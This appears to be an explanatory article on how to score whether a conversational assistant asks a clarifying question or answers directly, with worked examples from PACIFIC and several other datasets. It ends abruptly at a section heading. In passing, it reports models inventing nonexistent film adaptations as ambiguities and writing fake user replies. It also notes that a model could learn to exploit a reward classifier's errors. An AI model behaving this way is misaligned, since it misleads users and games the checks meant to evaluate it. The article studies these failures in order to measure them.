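# Evaluating whether a conversational assistant should ask or answer

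## Asking and answering as two separate skills

People often leave something out of a request to a conversational assistant, such as the year they mean or which of two products they are talking about. The assistant can then ask a clarifying question, or it can pick one reading of the request and answer at once. Measuring how well it handles such requests means checking both whether it was right to ask or answer and whether the user got the right answer in the end.

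Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, print a dialogue that shows how these come apart. It comes from PACIFIC, a dataset of conversations about company accounts, and it concerns a table of a dairy company's net sales in thousands of dollars. Three rows are enough here:

| Product category | 2019 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cream and other | 4,228 | 5,276 |
| ProBugs Kefir | 2,780 | 2,795 |
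| Frozen Kefir | 1,617 | 1,434 |

The user asks for "net sales from cream and other" without naming a year. The table has figures for two years, so the assistant should ask which year the user means. In the dataset, the assistant does ask, the user replies "in 2018 and 2019 respectively", and the assistant gives 5,276 and 4,228.

A model in the assistant's place might reply 4,228, the most recent figure, without asking which year the user meant. This direct answer is wrong, and the error is hard to notice because the number is in the table and the user can't tell from the reply that the model guessed the year.

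The model might also ask when it has no need to. A moment later, the user says "How about ProBugs Kefir?" The earlier exchange has already settled the years, so the dataset's reply is 2,795 and 2,780. If the model asks "Which year?" again, the user loses a turn, though they may still get the right figures.

The model can also ask the right question and then get the answer wrong. The table lists 2019 before 2018, so a model that copies the row from left to right returns 4,228 and 5,276, which is the wrong order. Later in the same dialogue, the user wants a percentage change in net sales, the assistant asks which product category, and the user says frozen kefir. Sales rose by 183, which is 12.76% of the 2018 figure, so the correct answer is 12.76. A model could ask the same clarifying question and still answer 11.32 by dividing by the 2019 figure.

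Full success takes both halves: the model asks which year, then gives 5,276 and 4,228 in that order.

Giving the figures for both years straight away would have suited the user perfectly in this dialogue. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows an assistant to offer several answers at once, as a third option beside asking and answering. But PACIFIC has only two moves, so a reply with both figures counts as answering when the model should have asked. Listing every answer would also be less useful with ten years or thirty products, because the user would have to search through a page of numbers.

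Su and Healey call the two skills clarification policy and post-clarification answering. The clarification policy is the model's rule for choosing between asking a clarifying question and answering directly. The rule need not be written down. It can come from training or from a prompt, and researchers infer it from what the model does. Post-clarification answering is producing the correct final answer once the model has the missing detail. A user turn is ambiguous if it needs clarification and unambiguous if the assistant can answer it at once. "Gold" describes whatever the dataset supplies as correct, so here the gold clarifying question is "Which year are you asking about?" and the gold answer consists of 5,276 and 4,228.

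### The datasets

*PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022) adapts TAT-QA, an older dataset of expert-annotated questions and answers about financial documents. Postgraduates in finance and similar subjects worked in pairs. One turned the standalone questions into a conversation, with follow-ups like the one about ProBugs Kefir, and made some of them ambiguous by leaving out a detail. The other wrote the clarifying questions. The resulting dataset has 2,757 conversations and 19,008 question-answer turns, about seven per conversation. In 2,462 of those turns, or 13%, the gold reply is a clarifying question. More than a third of the turns require arithmetic, and about a third require both a table and the surrounding text.

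Deng and colleagues split the assistant's job into three sub-tasks. The model first predicts whether the user's question needs clarifying, then writes a clarifying question if it does and answers if it doesn't.

On the test set, one version of their own system scored 91.1 for predicting the need to clarify, 91.1 for writing the question and 67.3 for answering. All three are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and balance what a system misses against what it gets wrong. They aren't strictly comparable, since the first counts yes-or-no decisions and the other two count overlap with a reference text. Clarifying questions in finance also tend to sound alike, which makes high overlap easier to achieve. A simple template method scored 72.8 for writing the question.

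Deng and colleagues examined 100 of the system's mistakes and attributed 59% to answering, because the system had picked the wrong evidence, missed some of the evidence or miscalculated. Another 18% were wrong decisions about whether to ask, and 7% were clarifying questions that missed the ambiguity. The system therefore also had trouble with asking, which accounted for a quarter of the mistakes even though only 13% of turns call for a clarifying question.

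*Abg-CoQA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), another dataset that comes up often in this work, contains 8,615 conversational questions about reading passages that range from children's stories to news. Crowd workers marked 994 of the questions as ambiguous. Each ambiguous question has a clarifying question and usually two or more possible replies to it, each with its own correct answer.

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced AmbigSQL, a dataset of user requests for information from a database, which the assistant must retrieve by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language. To create ambiguous requests, they had a language model rewrite clear ones from an older benchmark, for example changing "Return the number of airports" to "How many are there?" Half of the requests in the dataset are ambiguous.

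### Why one can be good while the other is bad

To see that the cream question needs a year, a model has to notice that two columns fit and that nothing earlier in the conversation shows which one the user means. It doesn't have to read any figures correctly. To answer, it has to combine the user's short reply with the original question, find the right cells and perhaps do a sum. There is no obvious reason why a model that is good at asking should be good at answering, or the other way round.

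Of two models tested on AmbigSQL, the one that was better at choosing whether to ask had a lower success rate after asking. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr, a small open model, to reproduce the gold replies in 250 conversations. It then chose correctly between asking and answering 99.8% of the time, but when it had asked a question, its final query returned the right result in only 50.7% of cases. Gemini Ultra, a far more capable Google model of the time, was given ten example conversations in its prompt. It chose correctly 60.7% of the time, on a test where always answering would score 50%, and got the right result in 71.0% of the cases where it asked. The two models asked in different conversations, and Gemini may have asked about easier requests, so the 50.7% and 71.0% aren't directly comparable. But since Zephyr chose correctly 99.8% of the time, its wrong results can hardly be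 due to poor choices about when to ask.

The same split appears on PACIFIC, where fine-tuning produced both versions of it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model. Its average answer score rose from 0.312 to 0.581 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it asked no clarifying questions. Su and Healey fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on the same dataset. Theirs asked on 71% of the ambiguous turns, but only 18% of those ended in a correct answer. Differences in the training data may partly explain the contrast, since Li and colleagues used about 1,300 selected conversations as a warm-up for a later stage of training.

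Asking more often does not by itself improve a model's answers. Li and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model ask before every answer. The model therefore caught every ambiguous turn, but its answer score was 0.177, well below the 0.312 it scored when it never asked.

The content of the question matters too. In another PACIFIC example from Li and colleagues, the user wanted an "operating loss carryforward amount" and the table again covered 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model answered 131,028. The model that Li and colleagues had trained asked which period the user meant, was told the end of 2019, and gave the correct 73,260. A score based only on whether a model chose correctly between asking and answering would rate the two equally, because both were right to ask.

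Models can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 general-knowledge questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked for an answer instead, the models typically gave one more than 95% of the time, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. I would discount this result somewhat.

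The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their apparent insight comes partly from a tendency to use that label. The second prompt also included an instruction to answer, but even allowing for both factors, the gap is very large.

Models can fail just as persistently at answering. Guo and colleagues gave models a passage about two books, along with the human-written question "Do you mean the first book?" and a reply to it. The models answered "green" whether the reply was yes or no, even though it supplied the missing detail.

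A wrong answer that follows the right question may also be worse for the user than the scores show. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that people who were asked clarifying questions spent less time checking the response and were more willing to use it unchanged. Errors on points the assistant had asked about were more likely to go uncorrected than other errors. Someone who has just told the assistant "2018 and 2019 respectively" probably feels that the years are settled, and so may not notice that the figures are swapped.

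The two skills are still linked in practice. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists the ideal conditions for asking: a direct answer would have been wrong, the question is relevant and the user can answer it, the model could not reach the correct answer without the reply, and the model knows enough to answer once it has the reply. The last condition depends on the model. If it can't work out a percentage change, asking which product the user means only delays the wrong answer. PACIFIC's labels don't account for this, and they mark asking as the correct move regardless of which model is being tested.

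### How the scoring developed

In 2021, Guo and colleagues scored models separately on detecting ambiguity, asking clarifying questions, and answering after clarification. Their best models reached an F1 of 23.6 for detecting ambiguity and 40.1 for answering, compared with 75.2 for people answering the same questions. They checked 50 of the models' clarifying questions by hand and judged 56% of them reasonable and helpful. But the answering task always supplied a clarifying question written by a person, so it didn't test how well a model answers after asking its own.

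PACIFIC brought asking and answering into one overall score in 2022, with a similar gap. As Chen and colleagues point out, the official score does not require the system to reach the correct answer after it has asked. A model that asks "Which year are you asking about?" gets full credit for that turn, whatever it would have done with the reply. (Chen and colleagues also write that Abg-CoQA only ever required answers. That is a mistake, since Guo and colleagues scored detection and question writing as well.)

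In 2024 Chen and colleagues scored both individual moves and whole conversations. They first checked whether the model had correctly chosen to ask or answer. If it had asked, a second language model replied as the user, and the conversation continued until there was a final answer to score. They also checked whether clarification helped on AmbigSQL. Gemini Ultra wrote a correct query 31.2% of the time from the ambiguous request alone, and 77.0% of the time when also given the gold clarifying exchange.

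When the final answer is wrong, the model may have chosen the wrong action, or it may have chosen the right one and made a mistake afterward. Su and Healey therefore added a score that counts final answers only where the model took the gold action. The score excludes a case where the model guesses 4,228 for cream, because it should not have answered, but counts it as a failure when the model asks which year and then reverses the two figures.

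Later papers have not all followed them. *CLAIM* (2026) divides the asking side more finely. It reports accuracy and F1 for the decision to ask, and scores the question separately on whether it targets the right kind of missing information and on how close its meaning is to that of the gold question. Li and colleagues report how often the model asks on ambiguous and on unambiguous turns. They also report an average answer score over every conversation in which the model asked, including those where it had no reason to.

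## Labelling what a turn calls for and what the model did

Every score for the decision to ask compares two labels. The gold action is whether the turn called for a question or an answer, and the observed action is which one the model gave. An error in either label makes the score wrong, and both are harder to assign correctly than they look.

### Where the gold action comes from

PACIFIC's annotators made questions ambiguous by leaving out a detail, and the gold actions come from these edits. Many of the original TAT-QA questions combine several details, such as a type of loan, a region and a date. The detail the annotator removed became the user's next message. In one example from Deng and colleagues, the original question is about the average recorded investment "of lease and loan receivables for Americas in December 2019". The annotator removed the receivables, which left "What is the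 average recorded investment for Americas in that time?" The gold action is to ask, and the gold clarifying question is "What kind of recorded investment are you asking about?"

The annotators also shortened follow-ups they wanted to keep clear, like the one about ProBugs Kefir, so a model that asks for clarification whenever a question is short will get these wrong.

Annotators deliberately introduced the ambiguity in PACIFIC, although Su and Healey describe it as "naturally occurring". The advantage is that the annotators knew exactly what was missing. The labels are less certain for turns they did not make ambiguous, because some of the original questions may already have had two readings.

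Two examples from Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens. In one, the user asks for the total liabilities of a company, IMFT. The table has figures for 2019 and 2018, so the model should ask which year the user means. In the other, the user asks "What was the net profit/(loss) after tax?" and the table again seems to cover two years, but the dataset's reply is a direct answer. Under these labels, asking for the year is right in the first case and wrong in the second. The second label is defensible because the text beside the table mentions only one figure, a loss of $9.8 million, though a careful accountant might still have asked.

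Removing a detail from a request can also leave one that most people would simply answer. One sample rewrite behind AmbigSQL takes a request for professionals who live in Indiana or have done more than two treatments, and removes the instruction to list their ID, last name and phone number. The gold reply asks which information the user wants, though many people would just send the names. Gemini Pro wrote a correct query for 28.5% of the ambiguous requests without any clarification, so for those requests the label calls for a question when a guess would have worked.

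### How far annotators agree

Two verifiers checked every turn in PACIFIC. Their first round found 212 mistakes, or 1.1% of turns, and Deng and colleagues report an agreement of 0.62 between them. This is presumably a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the verifiers had simply agreed on 62% of turns, they would have disagreed about thousands of them, which doesn't fit with 212 mistakes. If each verifier flagged about 1% of turns, a kappa of 0.62 would mean that they agreed on more than 99% of all turns, but that each flagged only about six in ten of the turns the other flagged.

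More importantly, the verifiers checked finished conversations for mistakes, such as a turn that didn't follow from the last one. They didn't independently decide whether each question needed clarifying. The 0.62 is therefore weak evidence about whether two people would choose the same gold action.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) checked this more directly for programming tasks. They had GPT-4o rewrite 750 clear tasks in three ways: removing the goal, removing a technical requirement, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Three senior software engineers then judged whether each task was impossible to solve without making assumptions, and whether a real user might have written it. Their agreement was 0.82 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and about 12% of the tasks had to be rewritten or thrown out. Agreement was probably easier than it would be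 on a mixture of clear and ambiguous tasks, because every task had been rewritten to make it ambiguous.

Questions from real users are harder to label. AmbigQA, a dataset from 2020, consists of questions people typed into Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for the possible answers to each question and wrote a more specific question for each answer. A question with several answers counts as ambiguous. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* reports that 8.5% of the questions in the development set, the part researchers usually test on, are labelled both ambiguous and unambiguous because annotators disagreed.

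Even that figure is too low as a measure of disagreement. The development set has 2,002 questions and 3,312 annotations, so at most 1,310 questions had more than one annotation. The 170 conflicts are therefore at least 13% of the questions where a conflict was possible. Only 0.1% of questions in the training set have conflicting labels, but hardly any questions in that set had a second annotation.

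Some of the labels are wrong. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) lists several AmbigQA questions that should not count as ambiguous. One is "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?", which is a single request with two parts. Another is about who landed the first quad jump in figure skating. The annotators had added the first woman to land one as a second answer, but this changes the question. By contrast, "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" does have two answers, one for botanists and one for cooks. Tang and colleagues corrected 96 AmbigQA questions by hand and added four of their own to make a cleaner test set, AmbigQA-HQ.

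Chen and colleagues found worse labels in CoSQL, an older set of conversations about databases. One of its "clarifying questions" is "You should ask at least 3 questions", apparently a crowd worker repeating the task instructions. They built AmbigSQL partly for this reason. They say the biggest limitation of their own work is the assumption that the need for clarification is objective, and they warn that models trained on noisy labels may learn to ask unnecessary questions.

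### Ambiguity that depends on the model

More careful annotation would fix many of these errors. But Tang and colleagues argue that even a perfect label for the question may not settle what a particular model should do. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has information about both films should ask which one the user means, but asking won't help a model that has information about only the 2016 film, because it has no other answer to choose from.

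They therefore separate two sets of answers to a question *x*. *W(x)* contains every correct answer under any reasonable reading. *M(x)* contains only those answers in *W(x)* that the model can reliably give. The gold action depends on the size of *M(x)*:

| Correct answers the model can reliably give | Gold action |
|---|---|
| None | Abstain, meaning decline to answer |
| One | Answer |
| Two or more | Ask |

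Whether to ask depends on how many different answers a question has, not how many readings. Tang and colleagues define a clarification as a more specific question with exactly one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. Two clarifications with the same answer count as one. If the same actor had voiced the snake in both films, the assistant would have no reason to ask.

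To find *M(x)* for a given model, they asked the model the specific question for each correct answer ten times. The model counted as knowing the answer if at least nine of the ten replies matched it. They did this for two Qwen3 models, GPT-5.4-mini, and GPT-5.5. The more capable models could give more of the correct answers, but even the best fell well short of the full set on average. The same question can therefore have three different gold actions for three different models.

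An assistant in use has no list of correct answers to check against, so Tang and colleagues also propose a way for the model to estimate that list. The model lists every plausible answer it can, and repeats this six times. For each answer, it writes a specific question that should lead to that answer, then responds to the question ten times. It keeps the answer if at least six of the ten responses match it. A name the model made up will often fail this test, because when asked about the film the name supposedly belongs to, the model gives a different name.

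The method, CircleClar, recovered the set of answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. On AmbigQA-HQ, it scored 74.1 out of 100 with GPT-5.4-mini, against 63.9 for the next best method. With GPT-5.5, it scored 68.9 and an older method scored 77.9, so the advantage may shrink as models improve. In most settings, CircleClar was also better than a prompt that simply told the model to choose between asking, answering and abstaining. Explaining the rule in the prompt made little difference.

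These results somewhat overstate CircleClar's performance, because Tang and colleagues built the gold labels with the same kind of repeated answering that the method uses, only with a stricter threshold. A method can also choose the right action for the wrong reason, for example by asking because it found two answers that are both false. When Tang and colleagues rescored the methods to also require correct answers, CircleClar was generally the best on AmbigQA-HQ, but results on the original AmbigQA were mixed.

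### Abstaining without a gold label

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* uses the same three actions but tests whether the model's choices lead to more correct answers, rather than assigning a gold action to each question. The model answers a question ten times, then gets those answers back in a new prompt and chooses an action. It should answer if they agree, ask if they reflect different readings of the question, and abstain if they simply contradict each other.

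The researchers tested this on six models with 1,832 AmbigQA questions and three versions of the prompt. With the best version for each model, accuracy was on average 18.5 percentage points higher than when the model answered straight away. Qwen3-14B went from 40.1% to 63.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59.1% to 69.8%. However, accuracy here excludes questions on which the model abstained, so it rises whenever a model declines a question it would have got wrong. This was the main source of the gain for the Qwen models. Gemini reached 67.4% when the prompt offered the three actions without the ten answers, so including the answers added little.

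How well Qwen3-14B seems to decide when to ask depends heavily on the choice of gold label. AmbigQA labels as ambiguous 61.3% of the questions the model chose to clarify and 53.7% of those it chose to answer, so by the dataset's labels its choices were barely better than chance. But they were sensible when judged by whether the model could answer correctly without asking. If it had answered every question straight away, it would have been right on 68.5% of those it chose to answer and only 16.5% of those it chose to clarify.

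It was much worse at distinguishing when to ask from when to abstain. If it had answered the questions on which it abstained, it would have been right on 12.2% of them, nearly the same rate as for the questions it asked the user to clarify. The models could detect that they were likely to be wrong, but often couldn't distinguish an ambiguous question from a gap in their own knowledge. Sometimes they invented an ambiguity to explain their own guesses. For instance, after naming several actors for one role, a model might ask the user to choose between film adaptations that don't exist.

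This may be why the same method did badly when Tang and colleagues tested it against their own labels. In most settings it was hardly better than always choosing the same action.

Fixed labels are better for comparing models, because every model is scored against the same answer key. They also suit tasks like PACIFIC, where the model is given the table. Nearly any model can find both 4,228 and 5,276 for cream, so the label would usually be "ask" under either definition. Labels that depend on the model are more useful for deciding how one assistant should behave when it answers from memory. They are a poor basis for ranking models, since a model that knew nothing could get a perfect score by always abstaining.

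They can also be unfair to the user. Suppose the user means the 1967 film and the model knows only the 2016 one. Under Tang and colleagues' rule, answering "Scarlett Johansson" counts as the right action, even though the user gets a wrong answer with no warning. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out readings that a model can recognise but can't answer. This seems a serious gap for a real assistant, which could at least say which film it was talking about.

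### Reading the action from the reply

The observed action has to come from the text of the model's reply. Chen and colleagues used a second language model, Gemini Ultra, to classify each reply, with ten worked examples in its prompt. Each example contains a conversation, the accompanying table, passage or database description, and a label marking the assistant's last reply as a clarifying question or a direct answer. They point out that this task is much easier than deciding whether a request is ambiguous, which is surely right, but they report no accuracy figure for the classifier.

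The classifier needs the context because the reply alone doesn't always show whether the model asked or answered. For an Abg-CoQA passage about two sisters, the user asks "What did Meghan ask?" and the correct answer is "Are you awake?" A rule that looked for question marks would mislabel this answer as a clarifying question.

Classifying replies is easier on AmbigSQL, since an answer is a database query and a question is an English sentence. Zephyr's score of 99.8% for choosing correctly there would hardly be possible if the classifier made many mistakes. On Abg-CoQA, where both kinds of reply are ordinary English, there is no such evidence that the classifier is accurate.

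A mistake by the classifier also affects the rest of the conversation, because the simulated user replies only when the classifier labels a turn as a question. If the classifier mistakes "Which year?" for an answer, the conversation stops and the scorer compares "Which year?" with the correct figure. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of classifier during training to decide which replies to reward. A model could therefore learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, and a test with the same classifier would not reveal this.

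Another approach is to have the model label its own action. Li and colleagues, who trained the Qwen model on PACIFIC, have the model mark each step as thinking, clarifying or answering. A clarifying step goes to the simulated user, and an answering step ends the conversation. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, the model writes the name of its strategy before its reply. These labels remove the need for a classifier, but they may not match the reply. A model might label its reply a clarifying question and then give a figure, so it is still worth reading a sample of replies.

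Offering the model a list of actions also changes how it behaves. With a prompt that let it choose between clarifying and answering, Qwen2.5-7B asked on 33% of PACIFIC's ambiguous turns and 41% of the unambiguous ones. When Su and Cardie simply had the same model answer AmbigQA questions, it asked on 0.3% of the ambiguous ones. The datasets are very different, so the prompt can't explain the whole gap. But a rate measured with a list of actions in the prompt is probably not the rate ordinary users would see.

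### Replies that fit neither label

Suppose the user asks for net sales from cream and other, and the model replies, "Net sales were 4,228 in 2019. Did you want 2018 instead?" The reply both answers and asks, so it matches the gold action, which is to ask, only if the scorer counts it as asking.

Su and Cardie allow a reply to have more than one label. Their judge, GPT-5-nano, decides separately whether the reply refuses, whether it asks a clarifying question and whether it gives an answer. A fourth label, "only answered", is for replies that answer without refusing or asking. This is a better record than a single label because anyone can later apply their own rule for classifying replies that do more than one of these things.

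The judge's labels contradict each other. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, the judge labelled 99.5% of replies as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal. At least 99.2% of replies should therefore have been labelled as only answering, but 91.7% were. Some of the replies in this gap of at least 7.5 percentage points may contain questions that the judge counted for one label but not the other. The gap is larger than the rate of asking that Su and Cardie were trying to measure. Calculating the answer-only label from the other three would remove the contradiction but not the underlying mistakes.

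A model can also answer and say which reading it has assumed, as in "In 2019, net sales were 4,228." The user can see that the model picked a year, and can correct it. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* checked by hand how two small models replied to 33 ambiguous questions. More than 94% of the replies were direct answers, but roughly half of all replies included some context of this kind. A scorer with only two labels treats these replies the same as a bare "4,228".

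Sometimes a model asks a question and then writes the user's reply itself. It asks "Which year?", writes "2019" as though the user had replied, and then gives 4,228 as its answer. A classifier that sees the whole text will probably label this an answer, and in effect it is one, since the user had no chance to reply. If the scorer cuts the text off after the question, the model gets credit for asking. Cutting is reasonable if the finished product would do the same, but the scorer should count these cases separately, because without the cut the user would see an invented reply.

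Other replies are phrased as questions but don't get the missing information. If the user says yes to "You'd like net sales from cream and other, is that right?", the model still doesn't have the year. A sensible test is whether different replies from the user would lead to different answers. Some questions that repeat the request pass this test. In AmbigSQL, "Are you asking about the Professionals?" is a gold clarifying question because the user originally wrote only "which ones".

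"Can you provide more details?" counts as a clarifying question under Su and Cardie's instructions to their judge. This is the right action label because the model did ask. Whether it asked the right question needs a separate score. "I can't tell which year you mean" is harder to label. It contains no question, and the judge might well call it a refusal, but most users would respond by naming a year.

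PACIFIC has no gold action for refusing, so a scorer has to decide how to count refusals. The worst choice is to count everything that isn't a question as an answer, because a model that refused every request would then match the gold action on 87% of turns.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

It would be simpler to give the model a quiz, asking it directly whether each question is ambiguous. The gap that Su and Cardie found between recognising ambiguity and asking about it shows why this can't replace watching what the model does. Their questions came from AmbigQA, and these are the results for six of the ten models, without any supporting passages:

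| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks on ambiguous questions | Asks on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

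Models that do better on the quiz don't reliably ask for clarification more often when they have to answer. GPT-4o recognised 80.3% of the ambiguous questions and GPT-4 only 15.0%, but both asked for clarification 0.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it asked slightly more on clear questions than on ambiguous ones.

Much of the models' apparent ability to spot ambiguous questions comes from calling clear questions ambiguous too. Averaging each model's accuracy on ambiguous questions with its accuracy on clear ones gives scores between 51% and 62% for the ten models, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 called about half of the rewritten questions ambiguous, although the annotators had written these to have only one reading. Some of these apparent errors may be due to AmbigQA's labels.

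Adding supporting passages from Wikipedia made the models ask even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 4.9% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 2.4% with them. GPT-4o also became less likely to call a question ambiguous in the quiz, whether or not it was. Su and Cardie suggest that the models take the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, instead of using them to look for other readings.

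These models are old by now, and GPT-4.1, one of the newest, came out in April 2025. One of Su and Cardie's tables lists Claude 4.5 models where the others list Claude 3.5, so the Claude results may come from newer versions. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* tested somewhat newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, and gave them each question with no instructions about strategy. These newer models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of questions.

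Tang and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.5 don't show whether later models ask more often on their own, because their prompts either offered the model a choice of actions or had it list possible answers. In *ClarEval*, the first reply is supposed to contain clarifying questions, so it doesn't measure how often a model would ask if a user just typed in a vague request. GPT-5-Coder's questions there covered 87% of what the user had left unsaid about their goals, so it can ask good questions when the task calls for them.

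## Scoring the decision to ask

Once a turn has a gold action and an observed action, it falls into one of four cells:

| | The model asks | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous turn | Justified question | Missed question |
| Unambiguous turn | Needless question | Justified answer |

"Which year are you asking about?" is a justified question after the request for net sales from cream, but a needless one after "How about ProBugs Kefir?" A justified answer doesn't have to be correct, because the table covers only the choice between asking and answering.

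Every score for the decision is calculated from these four counts. Papers usually report the scores without the counts, but two models with similar scores can behave very differently, so it helps to recover the counts when the reported numbers allow it.

### Recovering the counts

Su and Healey tested Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on PACIFIC before and after supervised fine-tuning (further training on example replies). Before tuning, the model took the gold action on 0.31% of ambiguous turns and 99.85% of unambiguous ones. After tuning, the figures were 68.13% and 98.66%.

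According to Deng and colleagues, PACIFIC's validation set, which researchers use to try out models, has 1,982 turns. The gold reply to 320 of them is a clarifying question. In the turn after each clarifying question, the user only supplies the missing detail, such as "in 2018 and 2019 respectively". If these 320 user turns count as part of the requests they complete, 1,662 turns remain, of which 320 are ambiguous and 1,342 unambiguous. The rates Su and Healey report match one question on the 320 ambiguous turns (0.31%) and 1,340 answers on the 1,342 unambiguous turns (99.85%).

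The same method works for Su and Healey's other model, Qwen2.5-7B. The counts below are derived, not published, but they match the published overall accuracy and F1 scores for both models to four decimal places.

| Policy | Justified questions | Missed questions | Needless questions | Justified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before tuning | 1 | 319 | 2 | 1,340 |
| Llama after tuning | 218 | 102 | 18 | 1,324 |
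| Qwen before tuning | 17 | 303 | 36 | 1,306 |
| Qwen after tuning | 228 | 92 | 12 | 1,330 |
| Always answering | 0 | 320 | 0 | 1,342 |

The last row is a baseline: an imaginary assistant that never asks anything.

### From counts to scores

Action accuracy is the share of turns on which the model took the gold action:

Action accuracy = (justified questions + justified answers) ÷ all turns

For Llama before tuning, this is (1 + 1,340) ÷ 1,662 = 80.7%. After tuning, it is (218 + 1,324) ÷ 1,662 = 92.8%.

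Two other scores keep the types of turn apart:

Ask recall = justified questions ÷ ambiguous turns

False-ask rate = needless questions ÷ unambiguous turns

Tuning raised Llama's ask recall from 0.3% (1 of 320) to 68.1% (218 of 320). Its false-ask rate also rose, from 0.1% (2 of 1,342) to 1.3% (18 of 1,342).

Ask precision starts from the questions the model asked, and gives the share that were justified:

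Ask precision = justified questions ÷ (justified questions + needless questions)

Before tuning, Llama asked three questions and one was justified, so its ask precision was 33.3%. After tuning, 218 of its 236 questions were justified, for a precision of 92.4%. Precision can be high even when recall is low. A model that asks once in 1,662 turns, and happens to be right, has perfect precision and a recall of 0.3%.

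F1 combines the two into one number that stays close to the lower of them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Llama's F1 for asking was 2 × 0.333 × 0.003 ÷ (0.333 + 0.003) = 0.006 before tuning, and 2 × 0.924 × 0.681 ÷ (0.924 + 0.681) = 0.784 after it.

F1 can also be calculated for the decision to answer. Precision is then the share of the model's direct answers that were given on unambiguous turns, and recall is the share of unambiguous turns that the model answered directly. Before tuning, precision was 1,340 ÷ 1,659 = 0.808, recall was 0.999, and F1 was 0.893. After tuning, precision was 1,324 ÷ (1,324 + 102) = 0.928, recall was 1,324 ÷ 1,342 = 0.987, and F1 was 0.957.

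Macro F1 and weighted F1 are two ways of averaging these:

Macro F1 = (ask F1 + answer F1) ÷ 2

Weighted F1 = (ambiguous turns × ask F1 + unambiguous turns × answer F1) ÷ all turns

| Score | Llama before tuning | Llama after tuning | Always answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action accuracy | 80.7% | 92.8% | 80.7% |
| Ask recall | 0.3% | 68.1% | 0% |
| False-ask rate | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Ask F1 | 0.006 | 0.784 | 0 |
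| Answer F1 | 0.893 | 0.957 | 0.893 |
| Macro F1 | 0.450 | 0.870 | 0.447 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.722 | 0.923 | 0.721 |

### Why accuracy flatters a model that never asks

The untuned Llama took the gold action on 1,341 turns, an accuracy of 80.7%, while always answering would be correct on 1,342. Accuracy can therefore be high even if a model never asks. Weighted F1 has the same weakness because four fifths of its weight is on answering. Macro F1 reveals the problem because it weights asking and answering equally, so a model that never asks scores 0 on half of it.

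The untuned Qwen's accuracy of 79.6% was lower than that of always answering, but its macro F1 of 0.488 was higher. It asked 53 questions, of which 17 were justified. Whether this is better than never asking depends on whether the benefit of catching 17 ambiguous requests outweighs the harm of 36 needless interruptions, and neither score measures this.

Abg-CoQA, the set of questions about reading passages, has even fewer ambiguous turns. One model that Chen and colleagues tested on it tied for the highest action accuracy in their comparison, 88.0%, but its macro F1 was only 46.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. A model that never asked would get almost exactly these scores. If 88% of turns are unambiguous, always answering gives an F1 of 2 × 0.88 ÷ (1 + 0.88) = 93.6% for answering and 0% for asking, which average to 46.8%. The model can therefore have asked hardly any justified questions. Gemini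 Ultra had a slightly lower accuracy of 87.5%, but its macro F1 was 54.3.

Macro F1 is also incomplete, because it doesn't show whether a model asks too often or too rarely. In the same comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a standard prompt had nearly the same macro F1 (46.5) as the model that hardly ever asked, but an accuracy of only 51.8%. About 12% of turns were ambiguous, so the published scores are consistent with a model that asked on nearly nine in ten ambiguous turns and about half of the unambiguous ones. Gemini therefore needs to ask less often, while the other model needs to ask more often.

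Reporting ask recall and the false-ask rate together would have shown this at once. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports a similar pair for IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks for AI agents. It measures how often a model asks on the vague tasks and how often it answers directly on the clear ones. A high ask rate on vague tasks means little without the rate of direct answers on clear ones. *CLEAT* (2026), which also uses IN3, found that methods with similar ask rates on vague tasks could differ substantially in overall accuracy. Its own method asked on 85.6% of vague tasks and chose correctly on 83.95% of all tasks.

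### When macro F1 can't exceed 0.5

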